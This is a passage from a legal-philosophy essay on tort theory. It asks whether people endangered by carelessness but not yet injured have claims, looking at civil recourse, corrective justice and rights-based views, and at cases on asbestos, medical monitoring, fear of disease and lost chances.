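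Zipursky argues that courts usually award only compensation because a plaintiff who takes more than she needs to restore herself is being vindictive, which the law normally forbids. The law makes an exception and allows punitive damages when the defendant wronged her deliberately, much as a rule might let someone return an intentional punch but not an accidental one. This fits the punitive award against Steenberg Homes, which deliberately trespassed on the Jacques' field. Zipursky says he is describing a principle in the law and not defending the impulse behind it.

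The variety of remedies is a stronger objection to Coleman than to Weinrib, whose account of rights already covers nominal damages and injunctions. But Weinrib cannot explain punitive damages, which he rejects as foreign to private law. Zipursky considers this a weakness in a theory that claims to interpret the law, because courts have long awarded such damages.

### Why an endangered person has no claim

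A healthy neighbour might argue that she needs only to have been wronged to sue, that the plant wronged her by carelessly endangering her, and that she wants only a token sum. Zipursky would answer that she has misidentified the wrong. The rules of tort law forbid people to treat one another in certain ways. "X battered Y" names the person wronged as well as the wrongdoer, unlike "X committed arson", and only the person wronged can sue for a tort. On the injury reading, the rule in negligence forbids carelessly injuring someone, and on the day of the release the plant has not yet injured anybody.

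The neighbour is excluded by the premise that only a breach of the duty of non-injury wrongs anyone in tort, which Zipursky also relied on in his answer to Waldron. The two-person form alone does not exclude her, because "X endangered Y" also names two people.

The comparison with self-defence makes it harder to accept the premise that only an injury counts as a wrong. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman, a bystander may use force to stop him before he pulls the trigger. Once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber, there is nothing left to prevent, and on this premise there is also no wrong to answer.

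Legislatures can also create new wrongs. Zipursky mentions statutes that let people sue over eavesdropping and sex discrimination, and regards these as closely related to tort. A statute against careless endangerment could similarly give the plant's neighbours a right to sue. The theory therefore explains why they have no claim under current negligence law, but gives little reason to keep the law as it is.

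### Risk as an injury and risk as a cause

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, apply the theory to people who have been exposed to a danger but are not yet ill. Criminal law punishes attempts, but they maintain that there are no "inchoate" torts, meaning torts for conduct that would become a wrong if it ran its course. They think this is hard to explain if the purpose of tort law is deterrence, since dangerous conduct needs deterring whether or not it hurts anyone. It is easier to explain if the purpose is to let people answer wrongs done to them.

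They treat a claim that the risk is itself an injury differently from a claim that the risk has caused some other injury. The plaintiff in *Metro-North Commuter R.R. v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad worker exposed to asbestos, made the second kind of claim. He sued for his emotional distress and the cost of future check-ups, rather than for the value of the risk. Check-ups had found no disease, but one of his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, and the other put it at 1% to 3%.

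Goldberg and Zipursky reject claims for the risk itself because of their injury reading. They are more open to claims for fear, but only when the fear comes from exposure to an objective threat of injury or disease, and they call such claims close cousins of assault. The resemblance is limited, because assault can be committed with an unloaded pistol, but a neighbour terrified by harmless dust would have no claim under their test.

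Under this requirement, the danger matters as more than a cause of the suffering. Suppose that two people each lie awake for a month because of clouds that look identical, but only one cloud was toxic. They suffer equally, but only the person exposed to the toxic cloud could sue. Both may have had the same evidence of danger, in which case their fears were equally reasonable. The difference is easier to understand if exposing someone to a real danger already wrongs her, which Goldberg and Zipursky deny.

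Goldberg and Zipursky think a healthy person who asks for the cost of medical monitoring is seeking equitable relief, the family of remedies that includes injunctions, before the tort is complete, rather than damages for a completed tort. If a yearly scan costs $300, the court could order the plant to pay for each neighbour's scan as she has it, at a cost of up to $300,000 a year. A lump sum would leave each neighbour free to spend the money on something else, and Goldberg and Zipursky think their account explains courts' reluctance to award one.

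However, the principle of recourse gives powers only to people who have been wronged. On this account, the plant has wronged nobody yet and will never wrong about 990 of the people whose scans it pays for. Goldberg and Zipursky could reply that every precautionary injunction protects some people who would have escaped harm anyway. But each neighbour's 1% risk is far below what courts usually require for such an injunction, so they would need a lower threshold to order the plant to fund scans. That may be reasonable, since paying for a scan is a much lighter burden than closing a factory.

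Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, treats the cost of the tests as a financial loss that a negligent defendant should pay for, provided the tests would reasonably reduce the risk of future injury. He sees no principled reason to put present physical harms ahead of future ones. But he would subtract whatever the plaintiff's health insurance pays, to leave more of the defendant's money for people who are already hurt. His approach avoids the problem of incomplete torts, but a neighbour who needs no tests would still have nothing to claim.

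Goldberg and Zipursky restated the whole theory in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They describe torts as injurious wrongs, using "injury" broadly enough to include a harmless trespass. Their account therefore distinguishes interfering with someone from merely creating a chance of interfering with her. On their account, a stranger who walks across someone's field without permission commits a tort, but an owner who stores explosives badly does not if they never go off.

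The table sets civil recourse beside the two conceptions of corrective justice that Coleman and Weinrib defended.

| Conception | What must be true before a person may claim | Who has to answer the claim | A healthy neighbour of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment (Coleman's early view) | She has suffered a wrongful loss | Anyone, including a public fund | No claim, unless the risk is itself a loss |
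| Correlativity (Weinrib) | The defendant has broken a duty that matches her right | The defendant | No claim, unless she has a right not to be endangered |
| Civil recourse (Goldberg and Zipursky) | The defendant has committed a legally recognised wrong against her | The defendant, if she chooses to sue | No claim for the risk, but perhaps an order to fund tests |

### Whether the remedy is separate from the wrong

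In *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, Arthur Ripstein (2011) argues that civil recourse is a part of corrective justice or a complement to it, not an alternative. His main objection is that the wrong and the remedy rest on the same right. If someone takes another person's bicycle, the owner still has a right to it, and that right still limits what the taker may do. When a court orders the taker to return the bicycle, it enforces the right he violated, so it does not need a second principle about responding to wrongs.

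Ripstein agrees that nobody has a duty of repair until the plaintiff demands it and a court upholds her demand. The dispute concerns the two parties' rights, and each party may decide whether to insist on their own. The driver who waits for the cyclist to sue is therefore not a counterexample to Ripstein's version of corrective justice, though he remains one to Coleman's. Zipursky had dismissed as incoherent the idea that an injury creates a duty to pay that is defeated if the victim doesn't sue and revived if she does. On Ripstein's account, the plaintiff's right lasts from the injury to the lawsuit, so no duty to pay has to disappear and return.

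Ripstein also objects to Goldberg and Zipursky's 2006 description of tort as "a civilized alternative to vengeance". He thinks that restraining an impulse cannot account for the structure of the law. Zipursky had already denied that his theory rests on retribution, but the amount of damages remains a problem for him. The idea that taking more would be vindictive explains why the cyclist may not collect twice her loss, but not why she may collect all of it instead of half. Ripstein has the better argument here, because an appeal to what she had a right to keep explains why she may collect the full amount.

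The disagreement changes little for the healthy neighbours. Ripstein holds that merely putting a person's body or property at risk does not wrong her, because she can still use them as she sees fit.

In *The Right of Redress* (2020), Andrew Gold argues that private law often enables a person to undo a wrong done to her. As in corrective justice, the aim is to put something right, but as in recourse theory, the wronged person is the one who acts. A sick neighbour who collects $1 million undoes the wrong as far as money can, but it is difficult to say what a healthy neighbour would be undoing once the danger has passed.

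John Gardner's continuity thesis, set out in "What Is Tort Law For?" (2011), is more helpful to people who are still in danger. Gardner argued that the reasons for a duty remain after someone breaks it, and that the duty to repair exists to serve those reasons as well as they can still be served. For example, a man who promised to drive his neighbour to hospital at noon but forgot should drive her at one o'clock if that will still do some good.

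The plant had to take care because its substance could make people ill. It can still act for that reason after the release by warning the neighbours, paying for their scans, or buying each of them the $500 treatment that would remove her risk. If someone falls ill, compensation may be the best the plant can still do. The thesis therefore supports duties that begin before anyone has suffered a loss, although a court might not enforce them. It gives much less support for paying $10,000 to a neighbour whose danger has passed, because the money would not protect her health.

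## Ripstein and Stevens on rights and completed wrongs, 1999 to 2016

Under both corrective justice and civil recourse theory, the chemical plant's healthy neighbours need a right not to be endangered in order to have a claim. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that nobody can have a right against risk as such. The English legal scholar Robert Stevens also bases tort law on rights and does not include this one, but his account of damages implies that infringing it would warrant a substantial award if courts recognised it.

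### Whose loss it is

In *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999), Ripstein asked whose bad luck a particular misfortune is. For accidents, his answer relied on fair terms of interaction. Everyone wants both liberty to act and security against others' actions, but more liberty for drivers means less security for pedestrians. If drivers never had to take care, pedestrians would bear the whole burden of the drivers' liberty. If drivers had to pay for every injury, however careful they were, the pedestrians' interest in security would determine how much anyone could drive. Ripstein thought a duty of reasonable care treats the two groups as equals because it gives everyone the same liberty and security.

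The duty also determines who bears a loss. When a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, she bears the loss unless he was careless. If he was, the loss belongs to him, even though the broken leg is hers, and damages return it to him. Ripstein described the careless person as owning the risk but warned against taking the metaphor too literally.

This seems to give the neighbours a complaint on the day of the release, since the plant took more than its share of liberty and left each of them with less than her share of security. But Ripstein used fair terms to assign losses, and there is no loss to assign while everyone is well. If the disease comes, the plant will have to pay for it, and in that sense the risk was the plant's all along. However, a court can only make the plant pay money. The neighbours would still suffer the illness, and they have to live with the danger until it passes.

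### The completed wrong

In *Closing the Gap*, Ripstein (2008) started from rights instead of losses. He was answering the luck argument, the objection that when two drivers are equally careless, like Waldron's Fate and Fortune, only the one who hits somebody has to pay.

Ripstein compares this argument with scepticism about the senses. Someone who sees a tower and someone who only seems to see one both think that they see a tower. The sceptic concludes that the appearance is basic and that the real tower is something extra, which nobody can be sure of. In the same way, the luck argument treats Fate's glance at the advertisement as basic and the motorcyclist's broken back as something extra. (Nagel drew this parallel in the 1970s. Daniel Statman, who replied to Ripstein in the same journal issue, had explored it in 1991.)

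Ripstein thinks both arguments get the order backwards. A person who says "it looks red" stops short of claiming that it is red, and a person who says "I'll try to be there at ten" stops short of promising to be there. Appearing and trying make sense only as reduced versions of seeing and doing. Ripstein likewise treats the completed wrong as the basic case in law, and carelessness that injures nobody as derivative.

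He admits that he can show only that nobody has to accept the luck argument's starting point, not that it is impossible. Handfield and Pisciotta, who defend liability for risk, similarly admit that the simple version of the complaint about luck begs the question, because it assumes that the carelessness is itself the wrong. So the comparison with scepticism removes an objection to the harm requirement but gives no reason to accept the requirement.

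Ripstein finds the reason by asking when the state may use force against someone, whether through damages or imprisonment. Following Kant, he answers that force is legitimate only as part of a system that gives everyone equal freedom. Making Fate pay to deter other drivers would use him for a purpose he may not share, and making him pay to condemn him would be excessive. But the injured motorcyclist had a right to his own body before the accident, and Ripstein argues that a wrong cannot cancel a right. A debtor who loses $100 to a robber on his way to repay it still owes $100. Similarly, Fate still owes the motorcyclist what he had a right to, and since Fate cannot return a working spine, he has to pay what it was worth. Fortune has deprived nobody of anything, so the state has nothing to make him give back.

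Ripstein adds that anyone who objects to luck in tort should object to contract law too, since people who make bargains expose themselves to events they cannot control. He knows of only one critic of luck, Enoch, who has extended the objection to contract law.

### Why not a right against risk?

On Ripstein's account, an injury is a wrong only if it results from a danger greater than the risks people inevitably impose on each other. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the road. The House of Lords held that the club was not liable because the chance of such an accident was so small. Ripstein thinks no right was infringed in her case, because the risk was not excessive, or in the case of the neighbours, who face an excessive risk but have not been injured. He grants that people endangered by others have "something to complain about",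 but he denies that they have lost anything that was theirs.

Ripstein gives two reasons for denying that people have a right against risk. One is that such a right would give a person control over what belongs to others. A landowner cannot have a right to the sunlight that crosses the plot next door, because that right would let her decide what her neighbour may build there. For the same reason, he says, nobody can have a right to be free of risk as such.

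This argument is convincing against a right that would let a pedestrian veto ordinary driving, but much less so against a right not to face *unreasonable* risk. The plant's managers already need to take reasonable care to be sure of wronging nobody, and a claim for healthy neighbours would not require any more of them. Ripstein could reply that private law does not, strictly speaking, forbid carelessness that turns out to be harmless, so the new right would take away a freedom that lucky people now have. But nobody can plan to be lucky, and it is hard to see why equal freedom should include a freedom that people discover only afterwards.

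Ripstein's other reason is that a person in danger is as free as ever to use what is hers. This is true of the neighbour who never hears about the release, but less clearly true of someone who moves her family out for a month after learning that the explosives at the plant next door are unstable. Nobody has touched her house, yet she cannot sensibly live in it. Ripstein could compare the danger to the shadow cast by a neighbour's tall house, since both make her property less useful without taking it away. The comparison is harsh, because the neighbour who builds a tall house has done nothing unreasonable.

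### Failed crimes and harmless carelessness

If carelessness without injury is only derivatively wrong, the same seems true of a failed murder, yet the criminal law punishes it. Ripstein explains the difference by distinguishing the victim's right from the authority of the state. On his view, someone who lets himself into a house, naps in the owner's bed and leaves no trace has committed a crime because he knowingly used a means that the law prohibits. Any harm is incidental. Punishment upholds the state's entitlement to decide which means people may use, much as damages uphold the victim's right.

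A would-be murderer who misses has set out to break the law and has completed part of the forbidden act. Ripstein therefore calls the attempt a deficient version of the crime and thinks it suits a reduced punishment, giving the example of the Canadian criminal code, which halves the penalty. A driver who looks away from the road and hits nobody was not trying to hit anyone, so he has not failed at anything. Ripstein concludes that harmless carelessness is not even a deficient version of negligence.

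This explains why the state punishes attempts, but it does not show that a derivative wrong gives no claim to the person it threatened. The man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman has defied the law's authority, so the state may imprison him. On this account, she has no claim of her own if the gun does not fire, because she still has the full use of her body. Many people would think he did something to her as well as to the state.

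The plant's managers were careless and did not intend to hurt anyone, so the reasoning about attempts does not cover them. But Ripstein allows the state to make and enforce rules to protect public health. A regulator could therefore fine the plant for the release even while everyone was well.

### Using and damaging

*Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein's full account of tort law, develops the idea that each person is in charge of her own body and property and that nobody is in charge of anyone else. The two main ways to violate this are to use another person's body or property without permission, and to damage it as a side effect of using one's own things in an excessively risky way.

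On Ripstein's account, a harmless trespass is a wrong but a harmless danger is not. A man who naps in a stranger's bed without permission wrongs the owner even if he damages nothing, because he has decided how the bed is used, which is the owner's decision to make. Someone who uses only his own property does not wrong others unless he damages what belongs to them, and a danger that passes does no damage.

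| What happens | What it does to another person's body or property | A private wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A man naps in a stranger's bed and leaves no trace | Uses the bed | Yes |
| A careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg | Damages her body through excessive risk | Yes |
| A cricket ball hits a passer-by after a very unlikely stroke | Damages her body, but without excessive risk | No |
| The plant carelessly releases its substance and a neighbour stays well | Neither uses nor damages her body | No |
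| The plant secretly tests its substance on a neighbour, who stays well | Uses her body | Yes |

The last two rows could involve the same substance, the same dose and the same 1% chance of disease. If the managers released the substance to find out what it does to people, they would wrong all thousand neighbours at once, but if they released it to avoid buying a filter, they would wrong only the ten or so who fall ill. The secret test does seem worse, and Ripstein can explain why, since the managers would be treating their neighbours as equipment. But a neighbour who cared about her safety would have the same reason to want each release stopped.

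The distinction also removes a difficulty with the analogy to trespass, under which people with harmless dust on their lawns seemed to have a stronger claim than people who lived beside badly stored explosives. If the dust merely drifted there from the plant's work, it was a side effect that did no damage, so Ripstein can deny both groups a claim.

### Stevens and the price of a right

In *Torts and Rights* (2007), Stevens argues that the core of a tort is the infringement of a right, and that loss matters only to some of the damages. This explains why a court awards a dollar for a harmless trespass. It also explains why shopkeepers on an island recover nothing when a careless captain wrecks the bridge to it, since they lost money but had no right to the bridge.

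Stevens divides damages into two parts. One part compensates the plaintiff for the losses that followed from the wrong. The other is a substitute for the right itself, and a court can award it even if she is no worse off. One case that supports him is *The Mediana* (1900). A carelessly navigated steamship put a lightship out of service, and the harbour board replaced it with a spare it kept for such emergencies. The House of Lords still allowed substantial damages. Lord Halsbury remarked that a man who takes a chair from someone's room for a year cannot reduce the damages by showing that the owner seldom sat in it.

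If each neighbour had a right not to face unreasonable risk, a court that wanted a substitute for this right might ask what she could reasonably have charged for permission to infringe it. Few people would accept less than $10,000 for a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the plant would owe the thousand neighbours at least $10 million in total. Direct payment for risk would cost the same, but under this approach the court would not have to hold that risk is a harm. Stevens's theory could therefore make a right infringed without loss worth far more than the $1 it seemed to be worth in the trespass cases.

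In *Lumba*, the two falsely imprisoned men received only £1 each, which is hard to explain if damages substitute for the right. Three of the judges thought the sum too small, but a court that took the majority's approach would probably award the neighbours only a nominal sum too.

Stevens avoids the larger liability by defining the right more narrowly. On his view, negligence law protects a right against careless injury to one's body or property, so a neighbour who stays well has had no right infringed and is owed no damages. A broken leg counts as damage because it infringes the victim's right over her body, whether or not it costs her any money.

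The definition is consistent with Stevens's theory but does not follow from it. Because he denies that loss is the core of tort, he cannot defend the harm requirement as many lawyers would, by saying that damages make good a loss and a healthy person has none. He needs an argument about which rights people have, and he relies mostly on the rights that courts already recognise. If a court held that carelessly endangering someone infringes her right to safety, his account could accommodate the decision with little difficulty. Ripstein's could not, because he derives the boundary from the idea that each person is in charge of what is hers. His theory therefore defends the harm requirement better, but that defence depends on the weak argument from equal freedom.

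### Theories of the whole of tort

James Goudkamp and John Murphy criticise Stevens, Weinrib and Posner in *The Failure of Universal Theories of Tort Law* (2015) for offering theories that seem to cover tort law throughout the common law world. They compare the theories with appeal court decisions from several countries and find that each fails to account for a good deal of the law. *Private Wrongs* appeared a year later, but it is ambitious enough to be tested in the same way.

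Some of the rules described earlier are a problem for a theory that treats the infringement of a right as the core of tort. English libel claimants must now prove serious harm to their reputation, although publishing a false and damaging statement looks like a completed infringement of their right. The Supreme Court of Washington required proof of substantial damage when particles from a smelter settled on a family's land. Defenders of the theory have to explain these rules away or call them mistakes.

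Ripstein says in *Closing the Gap* that a legal system need not realise equal freedom perfectly, and that his account gives grounds for criticising the law where it falls short. This is a fair answer to Goudkamp and Murphy, but it means he cannot defend the harm requirement by pointing out that courts everywhere apply it. Stevens cannot treat the present list of rights as fixed either. The UK Parliament added a harm requirement to libel for practical reasons, including the protection of free speech, and a legislature could also remove the one in negligence for practical reasons.

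## What courts have decided about exposure without injury, 1987 to 2026

Since the 1980s, people exposed to asbestos, polluted water, tobacco smoke and other dangers have asked judges in North America and Britain to compensate them before they fell ill. Judges have nearly always refused to award damages for the risk itself. They have been more willing to help claimants who could also show a change in the body, a fear of disease, the cost of medical tests or a lost chance of recovery, though they disagree about all four.

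### Claims for the risk itself

Jackson Township, New Jersey, ran a landfill so badly that chemicals seeped into the wells of nearby homes. Experts found twelve chemicals in the water, four of them known to cause cancer, and 339 residents sued. A toxicologist testified that the residents' risk of cancer had risen, but he could not say by how much, because nobody knew how the chemicals acted together.

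In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), Justice Stein of the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted that the added risk was "clearly an 'injury'" under the statute governing claims against public bodies. He relied on the second *Restatement*, under which a person can suffer an injury without suffering harm, much as Chief Justice Holt had said in *Ashby*. But the court refused to let the residents recover for the risk. It thought juries would have no guide for setting damages for an unquantified risk of a disease that might never develop, and it feared vast numbers of claims. It acknowledged that most scholars favoured recovery, and invited the legislature to act.

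A dissenting judge pointed out that courts award damages for assault and trespass, which are also hard to price. The majority replied that an assault has already happened by the time of trial, whereas the disease may never happen. This reply works only if the residents were complaining about the disease. If they were complaining that the township had endangered them, the endangerment had also happened before the trial.

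The chemical plant's neighbours know that their risk is 1%, so the objection about numbers would not apply to them. But the New Jersey court left open claims only by people whose future illness was reasonably probable, and some other courts require the illness to be more likely than not. Under the stricter rule, a person with a 40% chance of cancer could not recover before falling ill, though someone with a 60% chance could. Shavell criticised the same kind of threshold in the rules on causation.

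The court did protect the residents' later claims. It said that if one of them fell ill, neither the time limit for suing nor the rule against splitting a dispute into several lawsuits would prevent a second suit.

Patricia Lowe, a smoker in Oregon, sued five tobacco companies on behalf of herself and about 400,000 others. In *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court of Oregon held that an increased risk of lung cancer was not enough for a negligence claim. The court relied on precedent and on a standard American treatise, which traces the requirement of damage to the action on the case.

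The Supreme Court of Canada gave a more theoretical reason in *Atlantic Lottery v Babstock* (2020). Two people sued a public lottery company on behalf of everyone who had paid to use its video gambling machines in Newfoundland and Labrador, alleging that the machines were deceptive and addictive. They asked for the company's profits without trying to prove that the machines had harmed any particular player.

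The judges disagreed about a separate contract claim but rejected the attempt to take the profits for negligence alone. Justice Brown, writing for the majority and citing Stevens, said that people have no right to be free from the prospect of damage, only a right not to suffer damage that results from unreasonable risk. He also relied on *Clements v Clements* (2012), in which the same court had used Weinrib's idea that negligence links the doer and the sufferer of a single harm.

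The decision in *Babstock* therefore rests partly on corrective justice, which explains why a player cannot claim the company's profits unless the company has wronged her. But it also rests on the ordinary rule that a court takes a defendant's profits only as a remedy for a completed wrong. To show that no such wrong had occurred, Brown had to read the duty of care as a duty not to cause injury, and correlativity alone does not establish that reading. In 2024 the Ontario Court of Appeal took a similar approach when it refused to let people who had swallowed a contaminated blood-pressure drug sue over an increased risk of cancer.

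In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered claims against a credit reporting company that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses and kept the reports on the other 6,332 in its files. A federal statute let consumers sue over careless reporting, but the court held by five votes to four that the 6,332 could not sue in federal court for damages over the risk that TransUnion would send their reports to someone.

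In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Kavanaugh compared class members whose credit files were never sent to third parties to a woman who drives home a short distance ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. He thought she would ordinarily have reason to celebrate, not to sue. He accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify seeking an injunction, and he left open whether distress from knowing of a risk could support damages. Justice Thomas, who had written the opinion in *Uzuegbunam* three months earlier, dissented. He thought that people whose own legal rights have been violated need not show further harm.

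*TransUnion* limits what Congress could do for the plant's neighbours. Zipursky's theory allows a legislature to make careless endangerment a new wrong, but a federal court might still refuse to hear a damages claim from a neighbour who was never harmed. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so a state legislature would have more freedom.

### Changes in the body

In *Rothwell* (2007), the House of Lords considered claims by workers who had developed pleural plaques after their employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Pleural plaques are patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. They almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which can cause fatal diseases. English judges had awarded damages for plaques since the 1980s.

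The Lords held that the workers had no claim. Lord Hoffmann explained that damage means being physically or economically worse off, by more than a trivial amount, and that harmless plaques did not make anyone worse off. The workers also argued that the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety together amounted to damage. The Lords rejected this argument because none of the three was damage on its own, and combining them did not change that.

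The workers in *Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018) made catalytic converters. Their employer had failed to clean its factories properly, and contact with platinum salts had left them sensitised: their bodies had produced antibodies to the salts. They had no symptoms, but further contact was likely to cause an allergic reaction such as asthma. The company would no longer let them work near the salts, and they lost earnings. The lower courts treated this as a purely financial loss, for which claimants normally cannot recover damages in negligence.

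The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Black reasoned that the workers' bodies had changed in a way that reduced their capacity to work. Someone who became allergic to sunlight would be injured even if he stayed well by remaining indoors. The platinum workers likewise had to avoid something that had once been safe for them, whereas plaques do not change what a person can safely do.

| | *Rothwell* | *Dryden* |
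|---|---|---|
| Employer at fault | Yes | Yes |
| Change in the body | Plaques around the lungs | Antibodies to platinum salts |
| Symptoms | None | None |
| Effect of the change | None | The worker must avoid platinum salts |
| Danger without further exposure | Cancer and other asbestos diseases | None |
| Claim | Refused | Allowed |

The workers in greater danger lost their claims, while those who could stay well by avoiding a substance few people ever encounter won theirs. These results make sense if damage means having a body that can do less, but would be perverse if the court had been compensating people for risk. This understanding of damage is close to Ripstein's idea that a person is wronged when someone impairs the means she uses to pursue her purposes.

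The line between injury and no injury is still very thin. Suppose a platinum worker becomes sensitised on the day he retires. He will probably never be exposed to the salts again, so the change will affect his life no more than plaques would. Lady Black's reasoning about bodily capacity suggests that he has been injured, but her emphasis on workers having to change how they live suggests that he has not. Whether the plant's neighbours had a claim would also depend on an accident of biology. All thousand might have one if the substance made them allergic to a rare metal, but a 1% chance of a fatal disease gives them none.

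In 2009 the Scottish Parliament rejected the result in *Rothwell* by declaring that pleural plaques are damage, and Northern Ireland followed in 2011. A worker with plaques can therefore recover damages in Scotland but not in England. In the United States, the third *Restatement* defines physical harm as an impairment of the body and does not require the impairment to be serious. This might help a sensitised worker, but exposure that has not yet impaired the body would still fall outside the definition.

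### Fear

Michael Buckley, the railroad worker whom Goldberg and Zipursky discuss, spent three years removing insulation from pipes, which often left him covered in asbestos dust. His employer admitted negligence. He sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for an "injury", which courts interpret with the help of the common law.

Under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, a railroad worker with no physical injury could recover for distress if the defendant's negligence had caused a physical impact on him or put him in immediate danger of physical harm. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), Justice Breyer wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that inhaling a substance that might cause disease many years later is not a "physical impact". Buckley could not recover for his fear of disease unless he developed symptoms. A pedestrian narrowly missed by a car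 has a better claim under this test, although the danger to her may last only a second.

Breyer's reasons were mostly practical. An estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and judges would struggle to distinguish serious fear from slight fear. Buckley had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, and had kept smoking against his doctors' advice. Breyer also worried that paying frightened people now would leave less money for those who later fell ill. But he wrote that Buckley "has suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer". The remark was not part of the court's reasoning on liability, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that carelessness wrongs nobody until it injures someone.

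Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that six railroad workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, could recover damages for their fear of cancer. Justice Ginsburg held that people who already have a physical injury may recover for related fears, as people bitten by dogs had once recovered for their fear of rabies. The feared disease does not have to be likely, but the fear must be "genuine and serious". According to Courthouse News' *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker*, the Court later set aside a $5 million award because the jury had not been told that the fear must meet this standard.

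The railroad objected that asbestosis does not itself turn into cancer. If so, the workers feared cancer for the same reason Buckley did, because they had inhaled asbestos. Ginsburg replied that a negligent person who has caused bodily harm must pay for distress that results from the harm or from the conduct that caused it. The workers could therefore recover damages for their fear even if asbestosis had not caused it. There was some evidence for treating them differently from Buckley. About one in ten people with asbestosis dies of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, whereas Buckley's experts put his added risk at 5% or less. But the rule does not depend on those percentages, so a healthy worker with a 20% risk would still have no claim for fear.

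English law awards no damages for ordinary anxiety without an injury, but it counts a recognised psychiatric illness as an injury. One of the claimants in *Rothwell* became clinically depressed after learning about his plaques. He lost because his employer had no reason to expect a person of ordinary resilience to react this way.

French courts have gone further. In 2010 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, allowed workers from certain officially listed asbestos sites to recover damages for *préjudice d'anxiété*, the anxiety of knowing they might fall ill at any time. They did not have to be ill or attend regular check-ups. In 2019 the court extended this right to workers from other sites who could show a high risk of serious disease, and then to workers exposed to other toxic substances.

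French courts still require harm, but they count anxiety as harm. For workers from the listed sites, the courts presumed the anxiety, so in practice exposure was nearly enough. Workers from other sites have to prove that they personally suffered anxiety, which a worker who never learned of the danger could not do. An employer can defend itself against these claims by showing that it took the necessary precautions.

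### The cost of medical monitoring

The residents of Jackson Township lost their claim for the risk of disease but recovered the cost of monitoring for it. The jury awarded $8,204,500 for yearly examinations, or about $24,000 per resident, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey restored the award after a lower court set it aside. The judges reasoned that a doctor may sensibly recommend tests even when disease is unlikely, depending on how toxic the chemicals are, how serious the disease would be and how much early diagnosis would help. They also noted that a polluter is easier to identify soon after an exposure than decades later.

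The courts borrowed an example from an earlier case about orphans who survived a plane crash. A motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks a man down. The man's doctors order expensive tests for a head injury and find none. It seems clear that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests.

In *Lowe*, Justice Walters used the same example to show how little injury a person needs in order to recover, whereas the New Jersey court had used it to show that a person can recover for tests without being injured. Walters agreed that Lowe's claim should fail, because Lowe had not alleged any present physical harm, but she wrote separately to stress how fine the distinction was. A blow to the head counts as physical harm even if it causes no symptoms, and Walters thought that the harmful effect of a toxic substance on the body should count too.

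The majority in *Lowe* treated the cost of scans as a purely financial loss, like the losses of shopkeepers on an island whose bridge is wrecked. It found good arguments for and against allowing claims for monitoring, and followed Oregon's precedents. A later Oregon decision, described in Midpage's *Paul v. Providence Health System*, applied *Lowe* to patients who sought the cost of guarding against misuse of their personal information.

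Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years of medical monitoring, a total of $34,200. In one large group of cases, people injured by asbestos had settled for an average of about $12,500. The U.S. Supreme Court refused him a lump sum, partly because some of the money might pay for tests that his insurer or employer would have provided anyway. It observed that state courts that allowed monitoring claims had usually preferred a supervised fund, and it left open whether a more limited remedy might be available. That position is compatible with Goldberg and Zipursky's view of monitoring as a kind of equitable relief. Justices Ginsburg and Stevens would have let Buckley pursue the claim.

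State courts remain divided. The highest courts of California, Utah, West Virginia, Missouri and Maryland have allowed people without symptoms to recover monitoring costs in at least some circumstances. Michigan, Kentucky and Oregon have refused, and a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice cites a similar 2001 decision from Alabama. New York refused in 2013, and New Hampshire and Delaware refused in 2023. New Jersey itself later restricted recovery. Beveridge & Diamond's *Toxic Tort and Product Liability Quarterly* (2008) reports that the state's supreme court required a manifest physical injury for claims under the state's products liability statute.

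Massachusetts took a middle position. In 2009 its highest court recognised smokers' claims for medical monitoring, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2010) describes. The court required at least a subcellular change that substantially increased the risk of serious disease. Almost any carcinogen that has begun to do damage will cause such a change, so the court kept the language of injury while allowing claims by many people whose real complaint is the risk.

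A 2022 Vermont statute lets people recover monitoring costs, without proving present injury, from the owners of large facilities that exposed them to toxic substances. Drafts of the concluding volume of the third *Restatement* would also allow recovery without bodily harm, under conditions much like New Jersey's.

### Lost chances

Oregon's supreme court has treated a lost chance differently from an added risk. In 2006 it held that the state's wrongful death statute required proof that a doctor had caused the patient's death, and that a 30% reduction in his chance of survival was not enough. In *Smith v. Providence* (2017), it held that a patient who had suffered a stroke could sue for the loss of a one-in-three chance of a better recovery. But under *Lowe*, which remains the law in Oregon, a smoker has no claim for an increased chance of cancer.

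The two positions are compatible because the stroke patient had already suffered lasting damage, and the lost chance was a way of handling uncertainty about what caused it. The House of Lords was less willing to compensate for a lost chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had mistaken a cancer for a harmless lump, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost by three votes to two. He was still alive when the Lords decided his case, so compensating him would have meant paying for an early death that might not happen.

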